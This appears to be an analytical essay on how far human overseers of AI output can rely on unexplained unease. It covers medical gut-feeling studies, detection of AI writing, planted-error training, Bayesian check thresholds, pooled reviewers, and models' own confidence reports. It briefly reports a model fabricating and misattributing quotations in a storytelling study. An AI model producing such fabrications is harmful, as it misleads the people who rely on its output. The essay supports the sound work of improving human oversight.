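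| Pattern | Wrong outputs that made her uneasy | Right outputs that made her uneasy | Error rate when uneasy | Error rate when calm | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 24 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 67% | 43% | 0.60 |
| Random | 18 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 12 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 33% | 57% | 0.40 |

Researchers should select the overseers on one set of outputs and test their unease on another, as Scott and colleagues did with early and late answers. They should use AUROC, since the M-ratio is meaningless for overseers who perform at chance. Distinguishing an AUROC of 0.55 from 0.5 with 80% power takes roughly 500 wrong and 500 right outputs that the overseers accepted, even if unease is rated on a fine scale, so researchers would have to combine results from many people.

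An overall AUROC of 0.5 would not prove that unease was random, because informative and misleading cases can cancel out. This happened in an experiment by Koriat that used equal numbers of questions that most people got right and questions that most people got wrong. The 120 students were right 49.8% of the time. The AUROC of their confidence was 0.52 overall, but 0.60 on the first type of question and 0.43 on the second. Average confidence was 70% on both types, so it could not be used to tell which questions were misleading. Researchers testing AI output should therefore also calculate AUROC separately for outputs that most other overseers judge correctly and outputs that most misjudge.

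Koriat's experiment comes close to this test, but it concerned the students' own answers, and they were at chance only because he had balanced the questions. It is unclear whether anyone has run the test on AI output. The people who checked picture descriptions for Zhu and colleagues, and those who checked video scores for Dong and colleagues, were well above chance, so those results cannot show what happens when people lack the relevant knowledge.

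Wen and colleagues' evaluators came closer to the right conditions, because they misjudged most of the story model's answers after its training. Their growing confidence in wrong answers could be a sign that their feelings were misleading. To show this, though, they would also have to be less confident about the right answers they approved than about the wrong ones they approved.

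## Does experience make the feeling trustworthy?

The students who judged letter strings had about four minutes to pick up the rules. A nurse who has looked after sick newborns for years has had far more practice, and she may be right to act on a feeling she can't explain. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs, including some that were not yet in the nursing or medical literature.

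### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Daniel Kahneman studied the flaws of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein studied experts who use it well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings up information stored in memory.

Recognition of this kind requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning things a person could notice that reliably predict what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. A share trader can practise for just as long without learning to sense which share will rise, because the price already reflects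 any public information that would predict a rise.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected the patients and his hunches came true.

Feeling certain about an intuition does not make it trustworthy. According to Kahneman and Klein, people cannot tell whether an intuition came from real skill or from a crude rule of thumb, because the two feel the same. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, even if the information is poor. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could foresee how each would do. The feeling persisted after statistics from the training school showed his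 assessments had almost no predictive value.

Kahneman and Klein think experts can notice when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern, an ability close to unease. But they think even experts are bad at judging which of their own intuitions are faulty. If they are right, an experienced overseer's unease is more useful when it is a reaction to the output than when it is doubt about her own verdict. People in the arithmetic experiment sensed many of their own errors, however, which suggests that self-monitoring is better than Kahneman and Klein think.

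### Doctors' gut feelings about cancer

Medicine has the best measurements of unexplained unease. A common definition describes a general practitioner's (GP's) gut feeling as concern about a bad outcome "even though specific indications are lacking". *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) combined four studies comparing patients whose GP had reported such a feeling with patients whose GP had not. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times as high when the GP had reported one (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94).

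The d' values in the table come from the counts in the review. A gut feeling about a patient with cancer is scored as a hit, and one about a patient without cancer as a false alarm.

| Patients | Cancer after a gut feeling | Cancer without one | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, general practice | 8 of 256 (3%) | 22 of 4,262 (0.5%) | 1.0 |
| Six European countries, abdominal symptoms | 64 of 1,097 (6%) | 65 of 5,167 (1%) | 1.0 |
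| Norway, general practice | 58 of 1,515 (4%) | 24 of 3,854 (0.6%) | 1.1 |
| Denmark, patients referred for cancer tests | 69 of 287 (24%) | 138 of 982 (14%) | 0.4 |

In the first three studies, a gut feeling was a false alarm at least 94% of the time, but it still distinguished patients with the disease from those without it fairly well. In the fourth, it was right far more often but distinguished them much less well. Those patients had already been referred, and 16% of them had cancer, so even a poor signal would often have been right. Likewise, an AI overseer whose hunches are usually wrong may still be good at sensing errors if the model rarely makes any.

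The pooled figure may overstate what the feeling itself contributes. Some of the studies asked about "suspicion", which could rest on a definite symptom such as weight loss. Friedemann Smith and colleagues say it is still unclear whether a gut feeling that accompanies known warning signs adds anything to them. Doctors also investigate more often when they are worried. In the Norwegian study, they investigated 89.5% of patients after a gut feeling and 30.6% of the others, so they were more likely to find any cancer that was present in the first group.

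Feelings that doctors report after the fact are even weaker evidence. Half of the 12 studies in the review were interviews or focus groups, in which GPs often recalled past cases. GPs may remember the worries that proved right and forget the others, as chatbot users may when a survey asks them to recall errors.

In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues, 2022), 155 Spanish GPs filled in a questionnaire about their feelings right after each consultation. They felt alarm about 22% of patients. Two months later, the researchers checked the records of 1,385 patients and found that 64 had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. The GPs had felt alarm about 59% of these 64 patients and about 21% of the rest, which gives a d' of about 1.1. Of the patients who had alarmed their GP, 12% had a serious diagnosis, compared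 with 2.5% of the others.

The odds of a serious diagnosis were 5.6 times as high when the GP felt a sense of alarm. This fell only to 5.3 after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age and sex, the type and length of the visit, and whether the patient had any symptom from a list associated with cancer. The feeling therefore added information to a simple checklist. The study did not compare it with the GP's own considered diagnosis, so it may not have added anything to that. These GPs also ordered more tests when they felt alarm, so some of the difference may again be due to the extra testing. Only nine of the 116 serious diagnoses within six months were cancer.

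Gut feelings seem to become more accurate with experience. In a Dutch study of 59 GPs, when GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred patients on a gut feeling, 43% of those patients were diagnosed with cancer within three months. For less experienced GPs, the figure was 26%. But gut feelings were also more often right about older patients, so the experienced GPs may have done better partly because they saw older patients.

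### Nurses' worry

Many hospitals let nurses call for urgent help simply because they are worried. In *When Nurses Worry*, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note that nurses use this criterion when other signs don't show that a patient is getting worse, though the meaning of worry isn't always clear. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a 2015 review by Douw and colleagues, found 37 signs behind the worry and sorted them into ten groups. Nurses often described worrying before the patient's vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, had changed. But most of this evidence was retrospective too.

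Douw and colleagues then had nurses on three Dutch surgical wards record their worry as they worked. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) covers a year of these records. Vital signs were normal in 18,727 measurements, and nurses were worried in 605 of these (3%). They called a doctor 62 times, and more than half the calls led to a necessary intervention. This resembles a test of incremental validity, because the standard check had found nothing wrong. But the nurses presumably called about the patients who worried them most, and the figures do not show how often patients deteriorated when vital signs were normal and the nurse was not worried.

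A study of 3,522 patients on Dutch surgical wards compared nurses' worry with vital signs more directly. Of these patients, 102 died unexpectedly or needed unplanned intensive or high-dependency care. A score based on vital signs predicted these outcomes with an AUROC of 0.86, and worry alone with 0.81. Combining the score with worry and nine signs behind it, such as agitation or unusual breathing, raised the AUROC to 0.91. The nine signs alone reached 0.85, and adding worry raised this only to 0.87. So nurses noticed things that the vital signs did not capture, but most of the information in their worry was in signs they could learn to name.

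In *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses on four wards of an American hospital to score their worry from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and whenever it changed. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the scores predicted a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours with an AUROC of at least 0.92. Transfers were so rare that even a score of 3 or 4 meant only a 2.6% risk per day. Three reviewers who did not know the scores examined 492 cases in which a nurse had suspected deterioration, and confirmed 77% of them. The confirmation rate was 68% for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% for more experienced nurses.

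The AUROC probably overstates the nurses' foresight. When their worry rose to 2 or more, they called a doctor or other clinician over 90% of the time, and the call could itself lead to a transfer. The nurses also knew the vital signs, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues say they cannot separate intuition from deliberate analysis.

*Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger advantage for nurses. A scale meant to capture their intuition identified nine of the ten patients who died, needed an urgent resuscitation call or went to intensive care unexpectedly within a day, whereas a vital-signs score identified three. With only ten such patients, both figures are very uncertain. The scale also covers nine specific signs, including lethargy and changes in skin colour, so it measures something closer to a list of objections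 than to unexplained unease.

### What nurses have that overseers of AI often lack

Romero-Brufau and colleagues suggest that nurses can learn to recognise deterioration because they observe patients repeatedly and get rapid, consistent feedback. A nurse who is wrongly calm about a patient will often find out within hours, because the patient gets visibly worse. The signs of infection also stay much the same from year to year.

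An overseer of AI hears much less about her mistakes. Suppose she reviews 5,000 outputs a year, of which 150 are wrong, and she catches half of the errors. If someone later tells her about one in ten of the 75 she missed, she will hear about seven or eight a year. By then she may not remember whether those outputs made her uneasy. The errors she hears about will also tend to be the ones with visible consequences, such as a guest without a room, so she will learn little about the rest.

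Her unease can also seem more accurate than it is, as the physician's hunches did. If she rejects whatever feels wrong and asks the model for a new version, she never learns whether the first version was correct. After a few years of this, she could be very sure of her instincts without having tested them.

Experience with people's work may not help much either, because models and people find different things hard. An editor might reasonably distrust a colleague's whole report after finding a mistake in simple addition, but the same mistake by a model is weaker evidence about the rest of its work. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how 577 people responded to errors in AI-generated diagrams. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more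 than errors on hard ones, so they may not have been judging the AI as they would a colleague. The experiment did not test whether people could sense which diagrams were wrong.

Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is usually patchy. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting signs of fraud. A programmer may likewise have learned how a model's database queries go wrong but have no feel for errors in its time-zone code.

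### People who recognise AI writing

Experience with AI can make people very good at recognizing AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to decide whether a person or an AI had written each article. One of their first five readers, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost always right, so the researchers recruited four more with similar experience. The table compares these five frequent users with four people who rarely or never used AI for writing, on the same 60 articles.

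| | Frequent users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles identified | 93% | 57% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | 4% | 52% |
| Approximate d' | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The frequent users judged 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. The other readers did little better than chance but were nearly as confident, which supports Kahneman and Klein's point about certainty.

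Russell and colleagues gave the readers no training or feedback. The frequent users had probably learned from their ordinary work, where every draft they requested from a chatbot was a labelled example of AI style, because they knew an AI had written it. But the false statements in a draft aren't marked, so the same years of use provide far fewer labelled examples of error.

Detecting AI authorship is a different task from detecting error. Russell and colleagues did not check whether the articles were accurate, because accuracy did not seem to be an important cue for their readers. An overseer usually already knows that the output came from an AI, so unease at text that sounds like a chatbot helps her find errors only if wrong answers sound more like a chatbot than right ones. The readers could also usually explain their verdicts. About 53% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary and 36%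 mentioned sentence structure, so much of their skill lay in cues they could name.

Even this skill can fail when a new model comes out. One frequent user identified between 87% and 100% of the AI-written articles in three batches by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When OpenAI released o1-Pro during the study, that reader identified only 17% of its articles, and none when the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. The reader had taken slang and contractions as signs of a human author, but o1-Pro used them too, and without feedback the reader had no way to know that these cues had stopped working. The other four frequent users did about as well as before, so a new model does not make everyone's experience useless.

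Feedback helps people learn to recognise AI writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. After each pair, they told some participants, chosen at random, whether they had answered correctly. Participants who got this feedback became more accurate, and their confidence became better calibrated. Those who didn't made the most errors when they felt most confident.

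Practice alone is harder to assess. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people could not distinguish AI-generated from human-written news. Their accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 judgements and then declined, apparently because of fatigue. However, participants averaged only about two judgements each, so this pattern depends on the few who made many.

### Practising on planted errors

An organisation can supply the missing feedback by planting errors in outputs it knows to be correct, then telling the overseer which errors she missed. If it planted 100 a year in the example above, she would get feedback on all 100 soon after each verdict. The teaching-video experts, who caught fewer than half of the errors planted in an AI's scores, would have had many missed errors to learn from. The organisation would also have to tell her when she had rejected a correct output, or she might learn to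 suspect everything.

Practice on planted errors will help overseers catch a model's real errors only if the planted ones resemble them. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Their first attempts were so basic that the AI systems found them immediately. To make the errors harder to find, the researchers had to delete important information as well as insert mistakes. Human overseers who trained only on inserted mistakes might get good at spotting altered sentences but still overlook a missing step.

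Planted errors can also teach a false pattern. A classroom study, *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), planted errors without warning so that students would encounter some while testing chatbots they had designed. A second model rated each student's instructions, and if the rating was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but wrong. The planted errors stopped once the instructions were good enough. This rewards careful instructions, but a student could conclude that a well-instructed chatbot doesn't make mistakes.

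Feedback may also help people reject an AI's wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants rejected wrong answers more often when they received both immediate feedback and payment for correct answers. Because the experiment combined the two, feedback may have taught people to recognise errors, or the money may have made them check more carefully.

Another approach is to teach people where a model tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use an AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then taught them the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and repeated the questions. Eighteen people became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). An earlier study by other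 researchers used the same lessons and found no gain in the accuracy of people's final answers. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can know the AI is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question.

The study was small, had no untrained comparison group and used the same questions twice. After the lessons, accuracy at predicting failure rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, apparently because people applied warnings that did not fit. More importantly, participants never saw the model's answers, only the questions. They learned which topics to be wary of, which would not help them sense which answers within a topic were wrong.

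Such lessons can go out of date as quickly as cues about style. Stringham and colleagues also looked for kinds of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11%, so it got at least four of the older model's five kinds wrong less than a third of the time.

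## How much weight should unexplained unease get, and what can replace it?

An organisation can treat an overseer's unease like a medical test that is often wrong, and work out how much each report of unease should change the estimated chance of error. It can get the figures from planted errors or from errors discovered later.

### From a feeling to a chance of error

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are wrong, and an overseer feels uneasy about 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. She feels uneasy three times as often about wrong outputs as about right ones, so the likelihood ratio of her unease is 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of error by this ratio:

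odds of error after unease = odds of error before × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Her unease raises them to 3 to 19, which is a chance of 3 in 22, or about 14%. If she feels calm, the ratio is 40/80, or 0.5, so the odds fall to 0.5 to 19, which is a chance of about 2.6%.

Now suppose that on tasks beyond her competence, she feels uneasy about 30% of the wrong outputs and 25% of the right ones.

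| | Within her competence | Beyond her competence |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of unease | 3 | 1.2 |
| Chance of error when uneasy | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of calm | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Chance of error when calm | 2.6% | 4.7% |

The base rate matters as much as the ratio. If the ratio is 3, unease means a 3% chance of error when the model is wrong 1% of the time, and a 56% chance when it is wrong 30% of the time. An overseer who learned how often her hunches were right on an older, weaker model will trust them too much on a better one.

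The ratio should also come from outputs she would otherwise have accepted, and be calculated separately for each kind of task. If the base rate already accounts for the model's weakness on a subject, her unease about the whole subject should not count as further evidence of error.

### When a further check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, s the chance that a further check finds the error if there is one, L the loss from an error that gets through, and C the cost of the check. On average the check saves p × s × L, so it is worth doing when

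p > C / (s × L)

If a check costs $20 and finds 80% of errors, and a missed error costs $400, checking an output is worthwhile when its chance of being wrong is above 20/320, or 6.25%. Within her competence, the overseer should therefore request checks only on the outputs that trouble her. In 1,000 outputs, that means 220 checks costing $4,400, which catch 24 errors and prevent $9,600 in losses. Checking all 1,000 would cost $4,000 more than it saved.

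Beyond her competence, the chance of error is below the threshold whether she is uneasy or calm, so checking the outputs that trouble her would cost slightly more than it saved. If a missed error cost $2,000 instead, the threshold would be 1.25%, and she should have everything checked on both kinds of task, whatever she felt. Her feeling can change the decision only when the threshold lies between the chance of error when she is calm and the chance when she is uneasy. That range is 2.6% to 13.6% within her competence but only 4.7% to 5.9% beyond it.

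The overseer's calm should therefore reassure her less on unfamiliar tasks. Feeling calm about an output should halve her estimate of the odds of error on a familiar task, but lower it by only 7% on an unfamiliar one. The model may also make more mistakes on unfamiliar tasks. If it is wrong on 15% of them, an output that leaves her calm still has a 14% chance of being wrong, slightly higher than that of an output that makes her uneasy on a familiar task.

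The value of a check also depends on who does it. If she would catch only 20% of the errors in unfamiliar work by rechecking it herself, the threshold for her own check rises to 25%. She would do better to pass the work to someone or something more likely to find any error.

### Can a feeling without a reason justify holding an output back?

These calculations assume that a feeling's accuracy is enough to justify acting on it. Philosophers disagree about a closely related question, what entitles people to the conclusions they draw in their own reasoning. Shea's *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* describes the dispute with an example from Paul Boghossian. A highly strung man finds himself concluding that there is much suffering in the world whenever he thinks that he is having fun, but the conclusion does not seem to him to follow.

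According to Boghossian, someone who infers a conclusion takes it to follow from the premises. This belief usually stays in the background, but the person can state it as a reason when challenged. Hilary Kornblith thinks this account requires too much reflection. When people examine their own reasoning, they often invent flattering explanations and are unlikely to become more reliable. He judges reasoning by whether the process is reliable and responds flexibly to new information.

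The two views differ on whether a programmer is justified in holding back the hotel booking code because of a feeling. If justification requires a reason she can state, she isn't justified until she finds the fault. If it requires only reliability, she is justified as long as such feelings tend to accompany errors in this kind of code, even if she doesn't know whether they do.

Shea defends a position in between. He argues that the step from one thought to another comes with a feeling of high or low reliability, which experience adjusts through contradictions, disappointed expectations and other people's reactions. For instance, philosophy students learn that assuming every description picks out a set of things can lead to contradictions. Afterwards they hesitate over that step before they recall why. A feeling of low reliability makes a person more likely to stop and think or look for more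 information. Shea suggests that this feeling may be the same as the feeling of error, or related to it.

On this account, a person does not need to justify the feeling itself. The only test is how well it tracks reliability, which the person usually cannot assess by introspection. Shea expects it to do so "not very well, but well enough to be useful". He also accepts that the feeling gives people less than full responsibility for their beliefs. Full responsibility includes being able to give reasons when others ask.

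Shea's proposal is about a person's own inferences, and the evidence for it comes mostly from related kinds of judgement. It extends fairly well to an overseer who follows a model's argument, because she has to take each step herself. Michael Dummett described a reader who understands every line of a mathematical proof but cannot see why one line follows from the line before. The proposal is of little use when the model simply states a number, because the overseer takes no step that could feel unreliable.

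The views differ less than they seem to on whether to hold an output back. At a 14% chance of error, the programmer should think the code is probably right and still ask for a check. If someone has kept a record, she can also justify the check without identifying a fault, because errors are about five times as common in code that makes her uneasy as in code that doesn't.

The disagreement matters more on a new kind of task, where nobody has a track record. Her feeling might be reliable there, but neither she nor her employer can tell, so it is hard to defend giving it much weight. The consequences for other people matter too. A colleague whose work is delayed for a check has less to complain about than one whose work is permanently rejected, who can fairly ask what is wrong with it.

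### Getting more from one overseer

The essay *In the AI Era, Reviewing Is Not Independent Judgment* recommends forming a view before seeing the AI's answer, for instance by writing down an estimate or a list of likely weak points.

An overseer could write down what she expects, read the model's answer, and rate her unease before opening the explanation, so that the explanation can't influence her rating. One reason to do this is that, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

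*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a related idea, advice that implied an answer without stating it. People relied on their own judgment more effectively, but they took significantly longer. Writing down an expectation won't help much when the task is beyond the overseer's competence, because a gap between her estimate and the model's answer is then more likely to be her own mistake.

Ratings on a scale preserve information that a yes-or-no report discards. The rates of 60% and 20% correspond to a d' of about 1.1. If her feelings follow the normal-curve model, the same overseer could sort outputs like this:

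| Her rating | Share of wrong outputs | Share of right outputs | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong unease | 18% | 2% | 30% |
| Mild unease | 42% | 18% | 11% |
| Slight doubt | 26% | 30% | 4% |
| None | 14% | 50% | 1.4% |

Having an overseer rate how strong her unease is helps most when few outputs can be checked. If her employer can check only 31 of every 1,000 outputs, checking the ones that trouble her strongly would find about nine errors, compared with about four if the 31 were chosen at random from all the outputs that made her uneasy. The rating should go straight to whoever assigns the checks, because people may notice a problem with an answer and still not change it.

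She can also try to find the cause of her unease. Shea separates the feeling that a step is reliable from the feeling that a conclusion is right, which also depends on how plausible and familiar the conclusion is. This distinction could help the overseer narrow her search. If every step feels sound but the conclusion seems odd, she should recheck the premises, and if her unease begins at one particular step, she should test that step.

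If an overseer searches for a fault and finds nothing, her suspicion should fall by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find a real one. If she would find a real fault half the time, a failed search lowers the chance of error from 14% to about 7%. That is still above the 6.25% threshold, so a colleague's check may be worthwhile. On an unfamiliar task where she would find one fault in ten, a failed search lowers the chance only from 5.9% to 5.4%. Kornblith's worry about invented explanations also applies here. An overseer who feels pressed to justify herself may settle on a harmless oddity, so someone should test the reason she gives.

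### Asking several reviewers

Suppose three reviewers each feel uneasy about 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, and their reactions are independent of one another within each group. Their likelihood ratios then multiply. When all three are uneasy, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the chance of error rises from 5% to 59%.

Real reviewers often react to the same things. They may share a misconception or dislike the same odd phrase. The middle row of the table covers the case where all three reviewers react identically to a random half of the outputs and independently to the rest.

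| How the reviewers react | Chance of error if all three are uneasy | Chance of error if all three are calm |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 59% | 0.7% |
| Identically half the time | 17% | 1.8% |
| Always identically | 14% | 2.6% |

Even partial overlap removes most of the benefit. For graded ratings, one can calculate the d' of the average of n equally good reviewers. If ρ is the correlation between any two reviewers' ratings among outputs of the same kind (all right or all wrong), then

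d' of the average = d' of one reviewer × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Three independent reviewers with a d' of 1.1 each reach a combined d' of 1.9. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, they reach 1.3, and adding more reviewers could not raise the combined d' past about 1.55.

Pooling looks even less promising when reviewers judge work beyond their competence. A hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 25% give a d' of only 0.15, so it would take about 53 independent reviewers to match one competent reviewer. If the reviewers' judgments had a correlation of 0.05, even thousands of them could not raise the pooled d' above 0.67. If wrong answers seem better than right ones to most reviewers, as in Koriat's misleading questions, adding reviewers makes the group more consistently wrong.

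Nobody seems to have measured how strongly unease about AI output is correlated across reviewers. Until someone does, a sensible precaution is to choose reviewers with different training and have them rate outputs separately, without seeing one another's ratings.

### Cues that make people feel more discerning

Designers have tried to help by marking doubtful passages or adding warnings. *More Is Not Better*, a 2026 study described in *In the AI Era, Reviewing Is Not Independent Judgment*, found that visual cues about uncertainty made participants feel better able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The cues did not improve their decisions, so in the terms used above, their likelihood ratio stayed the same.

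*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three interventions and likewise found that they made people less likely to follow bad advice mostly by making them less likely to follow any advice. Highlighting uncertain passages affected reliance least. Participants' confidence also rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model. A general disclaimer improved their choices and calibration, but only on law-school logic problems.

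An organisation that introduces such cues should therefore measure how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reject, because reviewers' reports that the cues help are weak evidence. Paying for accuracy is not a full remedy either. Marcoccia and colleagues found that such payments did not significantly change how confident people were once they had AI advice.

### Checks that do not depend on the overseer's feelings

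For some outputs, an automatic check can replace unexplained unease. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. If a model supplies such a proof and it passes, Dummett's reader no longer has to see why each line follows, and unease about a step in the proof deserves almost no weight.

The overseer still has to judge whether the proof is about the right statement. A programmer could have a checked proof that the booking code meets its specification, but if the specification assumes that every day has 24 hours, a guest could still find no room on the day the clocks change. A specification is usually much shorter than the code and closer to what a hotel's staff know, though, so their unease about it may be informative again.

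Most outputs that people oversee have no formal statement to prove. Tax advice depends on facts and interpretation, and a summary can be accurate but leave out what matters. Weaker automatic checks can still help with parts of this work. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested one such check with 26 creative professionals who were developing stories about climate change. Their software compared each quotation in the AI's text with the source documents and underlined strong matches in green, partial ones in yellow and weak ones in red.

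Of 1,340 quotations, the software marked 84 as partial or weak matches. The researchers reviewed these and found that 79 (94%) were wrong, including 37 that the model had made up and 36 that it had attributed to the wrong source. Few overseers' hunches could be right that often. However, the researchers did not report reviewing the green quotations, so the number of missed errors is unknown. A match also shows only that the words appear in the source, which could be mistaken or irrelevant.

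With the coloured lines, participants hovered over citations 21 times instead of 3.5, and more often over doubtful quotations than over green ones. They did not open significantly more sources, but they trusted the AI more, rating it 5.1 instead of 4.6 on a seven-point scale. Xu and colleagues see this as a possible step toward better-calibrated trust, but they did not measure whether the finished stories contained fewer errors.

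### The model's own confidence

Where no such check exists, an overseer can ask the model how confident it is. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and finds no consensus. Some studies credit models with something like metacognition, while others conclude that their confidence judgements are still poor. Researchers also use "metacognition" for several different abilities.

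Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, answer 7,227 trivia questions, and it got 75.5% right. Its stated confidence predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.74. They then showed the model its own answers and asked whether each was correct. It marked 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones as correct.

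The model therefore rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 16. If those rates held where 5% of answers are wrong, a rejection would raise the chance of error to about 46%, far more than a competent overseer's unease would. Its approval would lower the chance only to 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for a competent overseer's calm and 4.7% for the calm of an overseer beyond her competence.

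The researchers explain the result with Fleming and Daw's model, in which a partly separate evaluation can disagree with the answer. They trained a simple classifier on the AI model's internal activity just after each answer, and it predicted whether the AI model would go on to approve the answer with an AUROC of 0.986. That figure is for predicting the AI model's verdict, not whether the answer was right. The same activity also modestly predicted which wrong answers the AI model could correct on a second attempt (0.61), while its stated confidence did not (0.52).

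The activity also seems to help produce the verdict. When the researchers scrambled the answer, the model's d' for detecting errors fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the normal activity at that one position raised it to 0.89. The main findings held for a second, smaller model.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives reason for caution about models' stated confidence. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose between giving it to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". On average, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

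For four models that answered without written reasoning, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68. The probability the model assigned to its answer while producing it did better (0.62 to 0.80). After Kumaran removed what the two measures had in common, the rest of the stated confidence still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but not whether the answer was right. For models that reason first, the answer's probability was not clearly better than stated confidence, perhaps because their uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning.

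The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, the model's internal activity after an answer predicts what the model will do with that answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Stated confidence was more accurate on the trivia questions, but the two papers used different models and questions.

A second model's confidence may not add much. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve various problems. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Once the researchers set aside questions on which all the models agreed, confidence had little relation to performance. A model's self-assessment described other models' performance about as well as it described that model's own. Like the unease of an overseer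 who doubts every tax answer, a model's confidence can help identify difficult questions without showing which answers are wrong. But Moran and Whiting asked about ability in general, and a model may do better at judging an answer in front of it.

### What people gain from a model's confidence

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers tested how much an informative confidence score helps. On each of 100 trials, 110 people judged which of four colours had the most dots in a moving display. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and finally learned the correct one. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

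| AI's accuracy | AUROC of AI's confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People did as well with an AI that was right 55% of the time as with one that was right 66% of the time, when both AIs' confidence tracked their accuracy almost perfectly (0.99). But the language models in Kumaran's experiments scored far lower on this measure. At 0.76, close to Gemma's figure on the trivia questions, people's final accuracy was only two points higher than with uninformative confidence. The participants also had numerical confidence scores and feedback after every trial, which most overseers lack.

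Language models usually express doubt in words, and the wording affects how people respond. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), first-person hedges made people less likely to agree with a system's answers to medical questions. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of explanations matched the model's internal confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested advice about moves in a board game and found that hedged advice reduced acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 percentage points compared with unhedged descriptions. In a "self-hedged" version, where the model apparently chose its own hedges, acceptance of wrong moves was about 14 points higher than with the other hedged advice. Expressed doubt may therefore help an overseer much less when it is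 in the wrong places.

Showing users an AI's confidence at all carries a risk. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that users often trust an AI more when it gives high confidence ratings, even when its information is wrong.

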